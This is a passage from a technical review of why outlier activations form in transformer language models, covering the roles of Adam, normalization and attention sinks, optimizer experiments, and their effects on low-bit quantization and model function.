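The channels that contain outliers can change during training. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* that large values move between channels in the first few thousand steps and later settle in a small, fixed set. AdaHOP can calibrate after only 30 steps because it records only whether outliers lie in rows or columns, then looks for the specific rows or columns as training continues.

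Dong and colleagues periodically identify the largest channels and add back part of the error from rounding them, and they keep the most sensitive operations in higher precision. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with linear attention, which needs less compute than standard attention, the method reduced the loss gap between NVFP4 and 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.58%. The model had lighter tails than a comparable standard transformer over whole matrices, but individual blocks still contained sharp spikes.

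## Why do outliers line up with single coordinates?

Rotating a transformer's residual stream, and its weights to match, leaves the output unchanged. The function a model computes therefore cannot explain why its largest values sit in single coordinates, so the cause must lie in the training process. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested possible causes on the 200-million-parameter model in which they had counted outliers. Their results left Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models, as the most likely cause. Later experiments that replaced Adam have supported this, but have also revealed other causes.

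### Kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis

Counting outliers requires a threshold, so Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, which doesn't. Suppose the model has no preferred axes, so that each feature points in a random direction. Drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and scaling the resulting vector to length 1 gives a random direction, so a feature's coordinates look like Gaussian samples. An activation vector is a sum of such features, and sums of Gaussians are also Gaussian, so its coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3.

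In the trained model, the activations' kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

A kurtosis above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out. A model could store one feature in each coordinate, and if those features had Gaussian values, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning close to zero on most inputs.

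### Ruling out normalization and rounding

LayerNorm depends on the axes because it subtracts the mean across coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. Elhage and colleagues removed both sources of dependence by replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that uses a single gain for all coordinates. The new model performed as well as the original and its activations had tails at least as heavy, so outliers can form without LayerNorm.

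Another possible cause was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. In FP16, for example, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048. A model might avoid such errors by keeping large features in coordinates of their own. If so, rotating the trained weights should raise the model's loss, because it mixes large and small features in every coordinate. When Elhage and colleagues applied random rotations, the loss rose from about 3.02 by a tiny amount on average, much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

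Rounding could still matter during training. To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers.

The first model used one shared rotation R, multiplying every vector by Rᵀ before adding it to the stream and by R after reading it. In exact arithmetic these rotations cancel, so the weights receive the same gradients as in an ordinary model and only the rounding in the stream differs. The stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, the value for a Gaussian. But after R rotated the vectors back to the axes that the layers use, the tails were about as heavy as in the baseline. So the outliers follow the axes of the weights, which is strong evidence that rounding in the stream does not cause them.

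In the second model, every read and write had its own random rotation, so no two layers shared a basis. The stream's kurtosis was again about 3, but this time the layers' own axes showed only small tails, mostly early in the network. Apparently a single layer contributes little, and large outliers form only when many layers contribute to the same coordinates.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline. Transformers therefore don't need a common basis to train well, and the alignment seems to be a side effect.

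Elhage and colleagues identified Adam by elimination, as the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes. They did not train a model with a different optimizer, so they attributed the alignment to Adam only tentatively and left open that another mechanism might be responsible.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

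m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

After correcting both averages for having started at zero, it changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. At the first step, the corrected m is g and the corrected v is g², so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η, however large or small its gradient is.

Suppose two weights have gradient (3, 4). Rotating the axes can turn this gradient into (5, 0). If the optimizer treated all axes alike, computing the step from (5, 0) and rotating it back would give the same step as computing it from (3, 4).

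| | In the original axes | In the rotated axes | Rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Gradient descent step | (−3, −4) | (−5, 0) | (−3, −4) |
| Adam's first step | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

Gradient descent passes this test and is called rotation-equivariant. Adam fails it because the two versions of its step differ in both length and direction. The difference comes from v, which is computed by squaring each coordinate of the gradient. The average m doesn't contribute to it, because averaging commutes with rotation.

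*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) classifies nine optimizers by whether their updates are equivariant to rotation. It studies products of two matrices, UVᵀ, which stay the same when both factors are rotated together. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a variant of Adam called scalar-Adam are equivariant. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor are not, because each applies a nonlinear function to individual coordinates.

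For update rules that use only the current gradient matrix G, Singh gives an exact criterion. Such a rule is equivariant if and only if it has the form

H(GGᵀ)G

where H can be any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. Rotating G to GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the whole update simply becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ. Muon is an example. It writes its averaged gradient as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and replaces it with UVᵀ, which sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. For a rotated gradient UΣVᵀQ, the result is UVᵀQ, the same update rotated.

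Singh also tested this inside attention heads, where rotating the query and key weights together leaves the output unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but had different rotations of these weights. Both models in a pair saw the same data in the same order. The models in control pairs differed only by random changes of about 10⁻⁷. After one Adam step, the outputs of rotated pairs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of control pairs. By the end of training, the products of the query and key weights in rotated pairs differed by 56%. With ordinary gradient descent or scalar-Adam, rotated pairs drifted no further apart than control pairs.

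If the initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, any rotated version of them is equally likely. If the architecture and optimizer are also rotation-equivariant, each possible final model is exactly as likely as any rotated version of it. Large features would then line up with the coordinate axes no more often than with any other set of axes, which in thousands of dimensions means practically never. Adam breaks this symmetry, which makes alignment possible but does not imply that it must occur.

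### Training without Adam

The direct test is to train the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam. When a model with 12 million parameters is trained on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passes 100 with Adam but stays near 0 with SGD and momentum. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison is impractical for large models.

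Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimizers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. These models used a single normalization gain for all coordinates and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
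| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp divides by the size of recent gradients, as Adam does, but has no momentum. SGD with momentum does not do this division. The table therefore suggests that the division is the main cause of outliers and that adding momentum to it makes them worse.

OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues introduced, draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each set of weights and keeps it fixed. At every step, it multiplies the gradient by Q, computes Adam's two averages and the step in these rotated coordinates, and multiplies the step by Qᵀ before applying it. OrthoAdam still divides coordinate by coordinate, so it isn't equivariant either. But its preferred axes are random and differ from one weight matrix to the next, much like the independent rotations in Elhage and colleagues'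 last experiment, so no coordinate of the residual stream gets the same push from every layer.

This gives OrthoAdam nearly the same perplexity as Adam without the long training that SGD needs. Combined with the modified softmax, it also works in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Rounding that model's weights to 4 bits raised its perplexity only from 13.3 to 13.6, while the ordinary version's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578. The changes slowed the three smaller GPT-2 models by 9% to 20%.

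### The optimizer is not the only cause

Outliers returned when Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave RMSNorm a separate gain for each coordinate. Kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 380.9, higher than the 230.4 of an Adam-trained model with the same gains. Separate gains break the symmetry in the model's equations, whatever the optimizer does. Either these gains or Adam can be enough to produce outliers, so this result is consistent with the experiment in which outliers survived the removal of the gains.

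Attention also contributes. The next table shows the average kurtosis in longer-trained versions of the same GPT-2 model. It lists the first token, where massive activations usually occur, separately from all others.

| Softmax | Optimizer | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Modified | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
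| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Changing the optimizer mostly removes the outlier dimensions that run through all tokens, while changing the softmax mostly reduces the extra outliers at the first token. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated and need separate solutions.

Their Llama-style model doesn't fit this conclusion so well. With OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, its kurtosis was 435.8 for the first token and 169.5 for the others, nearly identical to Adam's 435.0 and 170.0. With OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, kurtosis fell to 4.2 and 6.9. Either the two causes interact in this architecture, or something went wrong in the run with OrthoAdam alone.

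### Separating size from alignment

He, Noci and colleagues, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, give a formula that helps to separate two questions: why activations have a large common component, and why it falls on single channels. They measure kurtosis differently from the other groups. For each channel j, they compute s_j, the root mean square of its activations over all tokens, and then

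Kurt = mean(s_j⁴) / (mean(s_j²))²

This equals 1 when all channels are equally large and d when a single channel holds everything.

Let X be the activation matrix for n tokens, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Then

n²d · Kurt + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)_ij² = Σ_{a,b} (XXᵀ)_ab²

The right side adds up the squared inner products between the vectors of tokens a and b, so it is large when the tokens' vectors resemble each other. The first term on the left measures outlier channels, and the second measures how strongly different channels vary together. Rotating the channels doesn't change the total, but it can shift the total from one term on the left to the other.

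If two tokens both have the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), all four inner products are 4, so the right side is 64. Kurtosis is 4, so the first term on the left is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the second is 0. If both vectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) instead, the right side is still 64, but kurtosis is 1, so the first term is 16 and the second is 48.

Token similarity therefore sets a total, and the optimizer can influence how much of it falls on single channels. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the layer with the highest kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar token vectors, with an average correlation above 0.8. He et al. note that the link between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer treats each coordinate separately.

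SOAP changes the optimizer's axes by computing a rotation from past gradients, running Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotating the step back. Because the axes come from the gradients, they rotate with the model instead of staying fixed to its coordinates. In a 130-million-parameter model, training with SOAP produced much smaller outliers than training with AdamW. Running Adafactor in rotated coordinates, which is close to Shampoo, also reduced the outliers.

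The paper's best-known result combines SOAP with a new transformer block that has no normalization layers at its inputs. With this combination, an OPT model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 14.87 after rounding to INT8, compared with 63.4 for the standard block with AdamW. The two models also differed in learning rate and in their use of dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. The comparisons in the table keep both constant.

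| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity at W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| New | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| New | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change alone prevents most of the damage, and both together prevent nearly all of it. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers result from an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers like Adam.

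Adjusting Adam gives further evidence. If ε is large compared with √v, Adam divides all gradients by nearly the same number and behaves more like SGD. Raising ε reduced kurtosis, as did lowering the learning rate. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cut peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, although the model learned more slowly. In the small OPT model with the standard block, the same change reduced kurtosis only from 61.4 to 43.6, and INT8 perplexity rose from 59 to 216, so a moderate fall in kurtosis evidently doesn't guarantee that rounding will do less harm.

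### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to remove every source of alignment at once in a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model. They trained most of the weights with Muon and gave each RMSNorm a single gain shared by all coordinates. They kept Adam for the embeddings, because Muon is slow on such large matrices, and added learned matrices after the embedding layer and before the final layer. These matrices can spread outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates, and one can multiply them into the neighbouring weights after training.

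The next table shows results after 100 billion training tokens. The last column shows results with one online Hadamard rotation added at the input to the down projection and the residual stream left unrotated.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity at W4A4KV4 | With Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 | 15.8 |
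| Muon for all layers | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 | 24.8 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 13.5 |

Muon alone is not enough. Adding only one of the other two changes left excess kurtosis at 67 or 703, depending on which was added. We would expect this from the symmetry argument, since a single component that works coordinate by coordinate is enough to make the axes special. Park and colleagues observe that once outliers form anywhere, they spread through the whole network.

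Rotating the down projection's input (the Hadamard column) lowers the Muon model's perplexity from about 10,000 to 15.8, which suggests that most of that model's remaining problem was at this input. The FFN's nonlinear function makes the axes special there under any optimizer. The same rotation hardly helps the Adam model, whose residual stream still has outliers.

Park and colleagues then trained two models on a trillion tokens, one with Adam and one with all three changes. Muon reached 97.9% of Adam's training speed, and the full method added about 2% to training time. With 4-bit weights and activations, the Adam model averaged 26.5 on ten tests, and the model with all three changes averaged 35.7. Most open models of similar size also scored close to guessing under this plain rounding, though rotations change these results.

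| 4-bit method | Perplexity, Adam | Perplexity, all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| Hadamard rotation in the FFN only | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

With QuaRot or SpinQuant, the Adam model comes within about two points of the model trained without outliers. Rotating a model after training therefore prevents most of the damage its outliers would have caused. The model trained without outliers is still better in every row, and it also benefits from rotation.

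The new model still has attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that receive most of a head's attention when the head has nothing useful to add. Some researchers had suspected that attention sinks cause massive activations, but Park and colleagues found no massive activations in the new model. In its sink heads, the large values in queries and keys were spread over many channels, while in the Adam model they were concentrated in a few. Models can evidently form attention sinks without aligned outliers.

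### Fewer outliers do not always mean better rounding

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers. For each size, they stopped all runs at the same loss and then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, without rotation. Muon's models consistently had the lowest ratio between a vector's largest and median magnitudes, and Shampoo's had the highest. Based on this ratio, one would expect rounding to harm Muon's models least.

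Neither the ratio nor kurtosis predicted accuracy after rounding. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 63.9% for models trained with Shampoo, 62.5% with AdamW and 47.8% with Muon. At 760 million, it was about 59% with Shampoo and AdamW, and between 46% and 54% with the other four optimizers.

To explain this, Vlassis and colleagues followed the relative squared error R through the network. After each module ℓ, they split it exactly into three parts:

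R_ℓ = A_ℓ + B_ℓ + C_ℓ

A is the error passed on from earlier modules, B is the new error from rounding this module, and C is their interaction. Outliers mainly affect B, but A was nearly always much larger, so how well a model works after rounding depends largely on how much its layers amplify the errors they receive. Linear layers amplified these errors most in models trained with Muon and least in those trained with AdamW or Shampoo. This may be because Muon's update strengthens all directions of a weight matrix equally, including those that carry little signal but some of the error.

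These results are compatible with Park and colleagues' experiments, where Muon without the other changes also failed at 4 bits until they added a rotation. Muon's disadvantage also shrinks when training includes rounding. Vlassis and colleagues trained models at 4 bits with a method that includes Hadamard rotations. At 1.5 billion parameters, Muon lost 2.1 points compared with 16-bit training, while AdamW lost 1.1 and Shampoo lost 0.8.

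Shampoo's large outliers are harder to reconcile with the theory, since Shampoo is equivariant. The models used the OLMo2 architecture, which includes RMSNorm. If RMSNorm's gains differed between coordinates, as they normally do, they could have produced the outliers, as they did with OrthoAdam. The outliers may also reflect where Vlassis and colleagues measured them, at the end of the network, where He and colleagues found that the usual remedies make little difference. No experiment has separated these explanations.

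### How a few coordinates win

It is still unclear how Adam's dependence on the axes produces a few very large coordinates. Singh points out that Adam is still equivariant to reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs, so it has no built-in preference for any particular coordinate. If the architecture is also symmetric, the positions of the outliers must depend on random factors such as the initial weights. This is consistent with the two copies of BERT whose outliers were in different coordinates.

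But chance doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow so much larger than the rest. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step had length 1.41 when both coordinates had a gradient, and length 1 when only one did. Equal-sized steps in every coordinate should therefore help a feature grow faster if it is spread out, so the concentration must come from something later in training.

Kaul et al. found that the largest weights in their models act on the outlier channels, for example by writing to them, so Adam must have given these weights unusually large updates over time. He et al. expanded the change in kurtosis in powers of the learning rate and found that the growth comes mainly from terms beyond the first order. This fits their finding that smaller learning rates produce smaller outliers, but it doesn't identify which coordinates will grow.

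Training a language model with scalar-Adam would be a useful test. Scalar-Adam divides every gradient coordinate by the same number, so it adapts its step size but remains equivariant. Singh measured which solutions it reaches, but not whether it produces outliers. If the model's activation kurtosis stayed near 3, that would show that dividing each coordinate separately causes the outliers, rather than adaptive step sizes in general.

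The evidence also conflicts on whether Adam benefits from the original axes. Models with independent rotations trained as well as the baseline, and OrthoAdam roughly matches Adam's perplexity. Yet Singh cites earlier work in which Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of their parameter space. The effect may depend on whether the rotation acts on the residual stream alone or mixes unrelated weights.

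Evidence is scarce for large models. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical article on speeding up Muon, lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 among the leading models that use Muon. The optimizer experiments described here stop at 1.5 billion parameters, apart from He and colleagues' short 7-billion-parameter runs, which all used AdamW. Going by Park and colleagues' results, a large model trained with Muon could still have strong outliers if it keeps separate gains or if its embeddings are trained with Adam.

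It is also unknown whether switching to Muon after pretraining would help. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that models fine-tuned with Muon were easier to quantize, but they later found that their software had used AdamW in both groups.

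## Do the outlier directions do anything the model needs?

A rotation spreads an outlier across the coordinates without removing it from the model. In the earlier worked example, the Hadamard matrix turned (70, 1, −2, 1.5) into (35.25, 32.75, 35.75, 36.25). No coordinate stands out, but the new vector still has a component of 70 along the direction ½ × (1, 1, 1, 1), which is where the rotation sends the first axis. The matching weights have rotated too, so this component affects the layer's output exactly as the original 70 did.

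The same holds for ablation, which means deleting part of a model to see what breaks. Zeroing the 70 in the original vector corresponds to subtracting 35 from every rotated coordinate. That leaves (0.25, −2.25, 0.75, 1.25), the rotated form of (0, 1, −2, 1.5), so by computational invariance both deletions do the same damage. An outlier's effect on the model therefore depends on its direction and size, and the results of experiments on unrotated models also apply to rotated ones.

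### Deleting outliers from trained models

Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions, at most seven per model, to zero before the attention projections. Perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, and the largest attention weight fell on average from about 40% to about 20%. Zeroing seven random dimensions raised perplexity by only 0.1%.

Sun and colleagues, who named massive activations, changed even fewer activation values. They intervened only at the layer where massive activations first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured accuracy as an average over five tests, on which guessing would score about 40%.

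| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting at most four activations to zero ruins LLaMA2-7B's performance, but replacing them with their averages over 100 other texts does no harm. These activations therefore carry almost no information about the current text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as biases, constants the model adds regardless of the input.

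As a control, they zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which had no effect. This control is weak, as is deleting random dimensions, because the deleted values are much smaller than the outliers. A fairer control would change the vector by as much as zeroing the outliers does, but in a random direction. Normalization also magnifies the damage from zeroing an outlier. A single value of 2,557 among 4,096 coordinates gives its token a root mean square of at least about 40, and RMSNorm divides all the token's values by that root mean square. Zeroing the large value makes the divisor much smaller, so the token's other values become much larger after normalization.

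Deleting outliers one at a time can instead understate what they do as a group. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested a partly trained Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Deleting one of the channels that carry its massive activations reduced attention to the sink token by 0.004 to 0.015. Deleting the top three together reduced it by 0.08, roughly three times the sum of their separate effects.

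*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large activations protect a model against small adversarial changes to its input. A large value can push a vector away from the points where the network's nonlinear functions bend, so a small change has less effect. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, 59.4% of predictions survived such an attack. Zeroing the four largest activations reduced this to 2.0%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57.3%. But zeroing the largest four also reduced accuracy without any attack, from 63.5% to 26.0%, so it is hard to tell a loss of robustness from general damage.

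All these experiments show that a trained model relies on its outliers, but only new training runs can show whether it could have learned to do without them. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value, so that tokens could attend to a constant instead of to the first token. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations. At least in this small model, tokens needed some constant to attend to, and massive activations were only one way to supply it.

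### Predicting frequent words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied outlier dimensions in the last layer, just before the model turns the vector into a prediction. They had eight models predict the next token after 100-word passages from Wikipedia, using 50,000 passages. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. They then set these dimensions to zero.

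| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
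| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, deleting the outlier dimensions made predictions less accurate and more varied. Deleting as many random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. The reverse experiment explains why losing the outlier dimensions has these effects. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B and zeroed the other 5,084, the model predicted just 195 different tokens and chose "the" 15,272 times. It was still right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when 36 random dimensions were kept.

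How this works is visible in the logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The logit of token t is a sum over dimensions, so it splits exactly into two parts:

logit_t = Σ_{k in O} x_k U_tk + Σ_{k not in O} x_k U_tk

where O is the set of outlier dimensions, x is the last-layer vector and U holds one row of weights per token. In Pythia-12B, the first part adds about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds against a token that gets nothing by about 150.

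Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B still push towards "the" by about the usual amount when the model predicts a rarer word such as "States", whether or not that prediction is correct. The model can predict "States" because the remaining dimensions add even more to that word's logit. The outlier dimensions therefore work much like a constant bias towards common words, and the other dimensions adjust the prediction to the context.

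Pythia-12B learned to favour common words before it had many outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, it already overused words such as "the", "that" and "and", but it had only one outlier dimension, and deleting that dimension changed nothing. Outlier dimensions became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and deleting them began to worsen the model's performance soon afterwards. By step 16,000, deleting them lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 34.3%.

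This account doesn't fit every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the tokens they favour nearly cancel out, and deleting these dimensions barely hurts performance. StableLM-2-12B gets much worse without them, but its predictions become less varied. Also, most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so favouring frequent words cannot be the main function of the dimensions that make rounding inaccurate throughout the network.

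### How an outlier rescales everything else

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that outliers in every layer serve a function they call outlier-driven rescaling. RMSNorm divides all coordinates by their root mean square, so a large value in one coordinate shrinks the others.

With all gains equal to 1, RMSNorm turns the vector (0, 1, 2, 2), whose root mean square is √(9/4) = 1.5, into (0, 0.67, 1.33, 1.33). If the first coordinate is 4 instead of 0, the root mean square rises to √(25/4) = 2.5 and the result is (1.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8). The last three values are 40% smaller, although their inputs are the same. A gain of 0.01 on the first coordinate then reduces its 1.6 to 0.016, so the next block receives the three smaller values and almost nothing of the outlier that shrank them.

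In general, let r be the outlier's share of the vector's length, |x_k|/‖x‖. The normalized vector has a mean square of 1, of which the other coordinates hold 1 − r². If the outlier's gain is at most ε times the largest gain, g_max, then

RMS(output) ≤ g_max √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

In the example, r is 0.8, which gives a bound of about 0.6. An outlier and its small gain let the model adjust the size of each token's vector after normalization, which would otherwise be about the same for every token.

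Attention sinks work similarly, with the softmax as the normalization. Suppose two ordinary tokens each have an exponentiated score of 1, so each gets half the attention. Adding a sink token with an exponentiated score of 8 reduces each share to 0.1. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a fifth.

The gains in trained models support this account. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that dimension 304 was large for every token. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain for dimension 304 fell as low as 0.004. The pattern was much milder in McClendon and colleagues' model with 51 million parameters, where the largest channel had a gain of 0.69 and the median gain was about 1.25.

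Rescaling does not require the outlier to lie along a coordinate axis. The normalization divisor depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. Once the gains are folded into the weights, those weights can zero out a direction that spans several coordinates as easily as a single coordinate.

### Training with the outliers suppressed

If outliers serve a purpose, preventing them should make training worse unless something else serves that purpose. Qiu and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, training each version on 120 billion tokens.

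| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Residual stream clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Residual stream clipped at 100 or 10 | none | training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
| DynamicTanh with gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
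| DynamicTanh with gates in both places | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so its output can be reduced without an attention sink. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, so no coordinate can rescale another.

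Clipping at 10 made training diverge in the ordinary model but worsened the gated model's result by only 0.003, so clipping alone does not explain the divergence. The remaining outliers mattered little once gates did the rescaling in attention. The table has one run per setting and no error ranges, so differences of a few thousandths may be noise.

PreAffine and GatedNorm aim at the outlier dimensions that remain. PreAffine multiplies the vector by learned factors before RMSNorm:

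PreAffine(x) = RMSNorm(λ ∘ x)

A large factor in λ can produce an outlier inside the normalization, so the residual stream no longer has to carry one. GatedNorm rescales the normalized vector y directly:

GatedNorm(y) = σ(W₂ swish(W₁ y)) ∘ y

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and swish is another smooth nonlinear function. The matrices W₁ and W₂ pass through only 16 dimensions, so in the 2-billion-parameter model they add 3.7 million parameters, or about 0.2%.

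Qiu and colleagues then trained versions of the 24.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and rounded their weights and activations to NVFP4. Scores are averages over eleven tests.

| Model | 16-bit score | FP4 score with SmoothQuant | Points lost | Points lost without SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.71 | 51.23 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 52.99 | 50.23 | 2.76 | 3.15 |
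| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.56 | 1.23 | 1.36 |

(The rounded scores in the first row differ by 1.48, but Qiu and colleagues give 1.50.) PreAffine roughly halved the largest activation but nearly doubled the loss from rounding. They attribute this to PreAffine moving the outliers into the normalization, where the model still depends on them. Compared with gated attention alone, GatedNorm reduces the loss from rounding by only about a quarter of a point. It improves the model more before rounding, although about 40% of that gain comes from a single mathematics test. All three models have gated attention, so the table doesn't show how much that contributes.

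Results from released models also suggest that massive activations and outlier dimensions serve different functions. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS uses learned attention sinks. Qiu and colleagues found no prominent massive activations in either model, but both still had outlier dimensions.

### The case that outliers are by-products

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about massive activations. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens, varying only the normalization. The "sink ratio" measures how common attention sinks are.

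| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Extra RMSNorm, with queries and keys normalized | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

All three changes greatly reduced the largest activation without making the model worse. Attention sinks remained, so they do not depend on massive activations.

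The DynamicTanh result conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' experiment, where the same replacement was by far the most harmful change that still allowed training to finish. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a peak rate of 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model without gates converged only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0003, which might be low enough for DynamicTanh to be stable. If so, outliers would mainly help a model tolerate high learning rates. Nobody seems to have tested this by training both kinds of model over the same range of rates.

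*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives a reason why the model might need its outlier directions. It reports that the first token receives the strongest gradients, because many later tokens attend to it and each sends a gradient back. RMSNorm divides gradients as well as activations by the token's root mean square, so a massive activation weakens the gradient at this token. McClendon and colleagues checked this by deleting large channels one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the token's root mean square stayed nearly constant whichever channel they deleted, so the weakening depends on the length of the whole vector and not on any particular coordinate.

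Much of the outliers' size depends on the training recipe. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed it, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity got slightly worse. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak.

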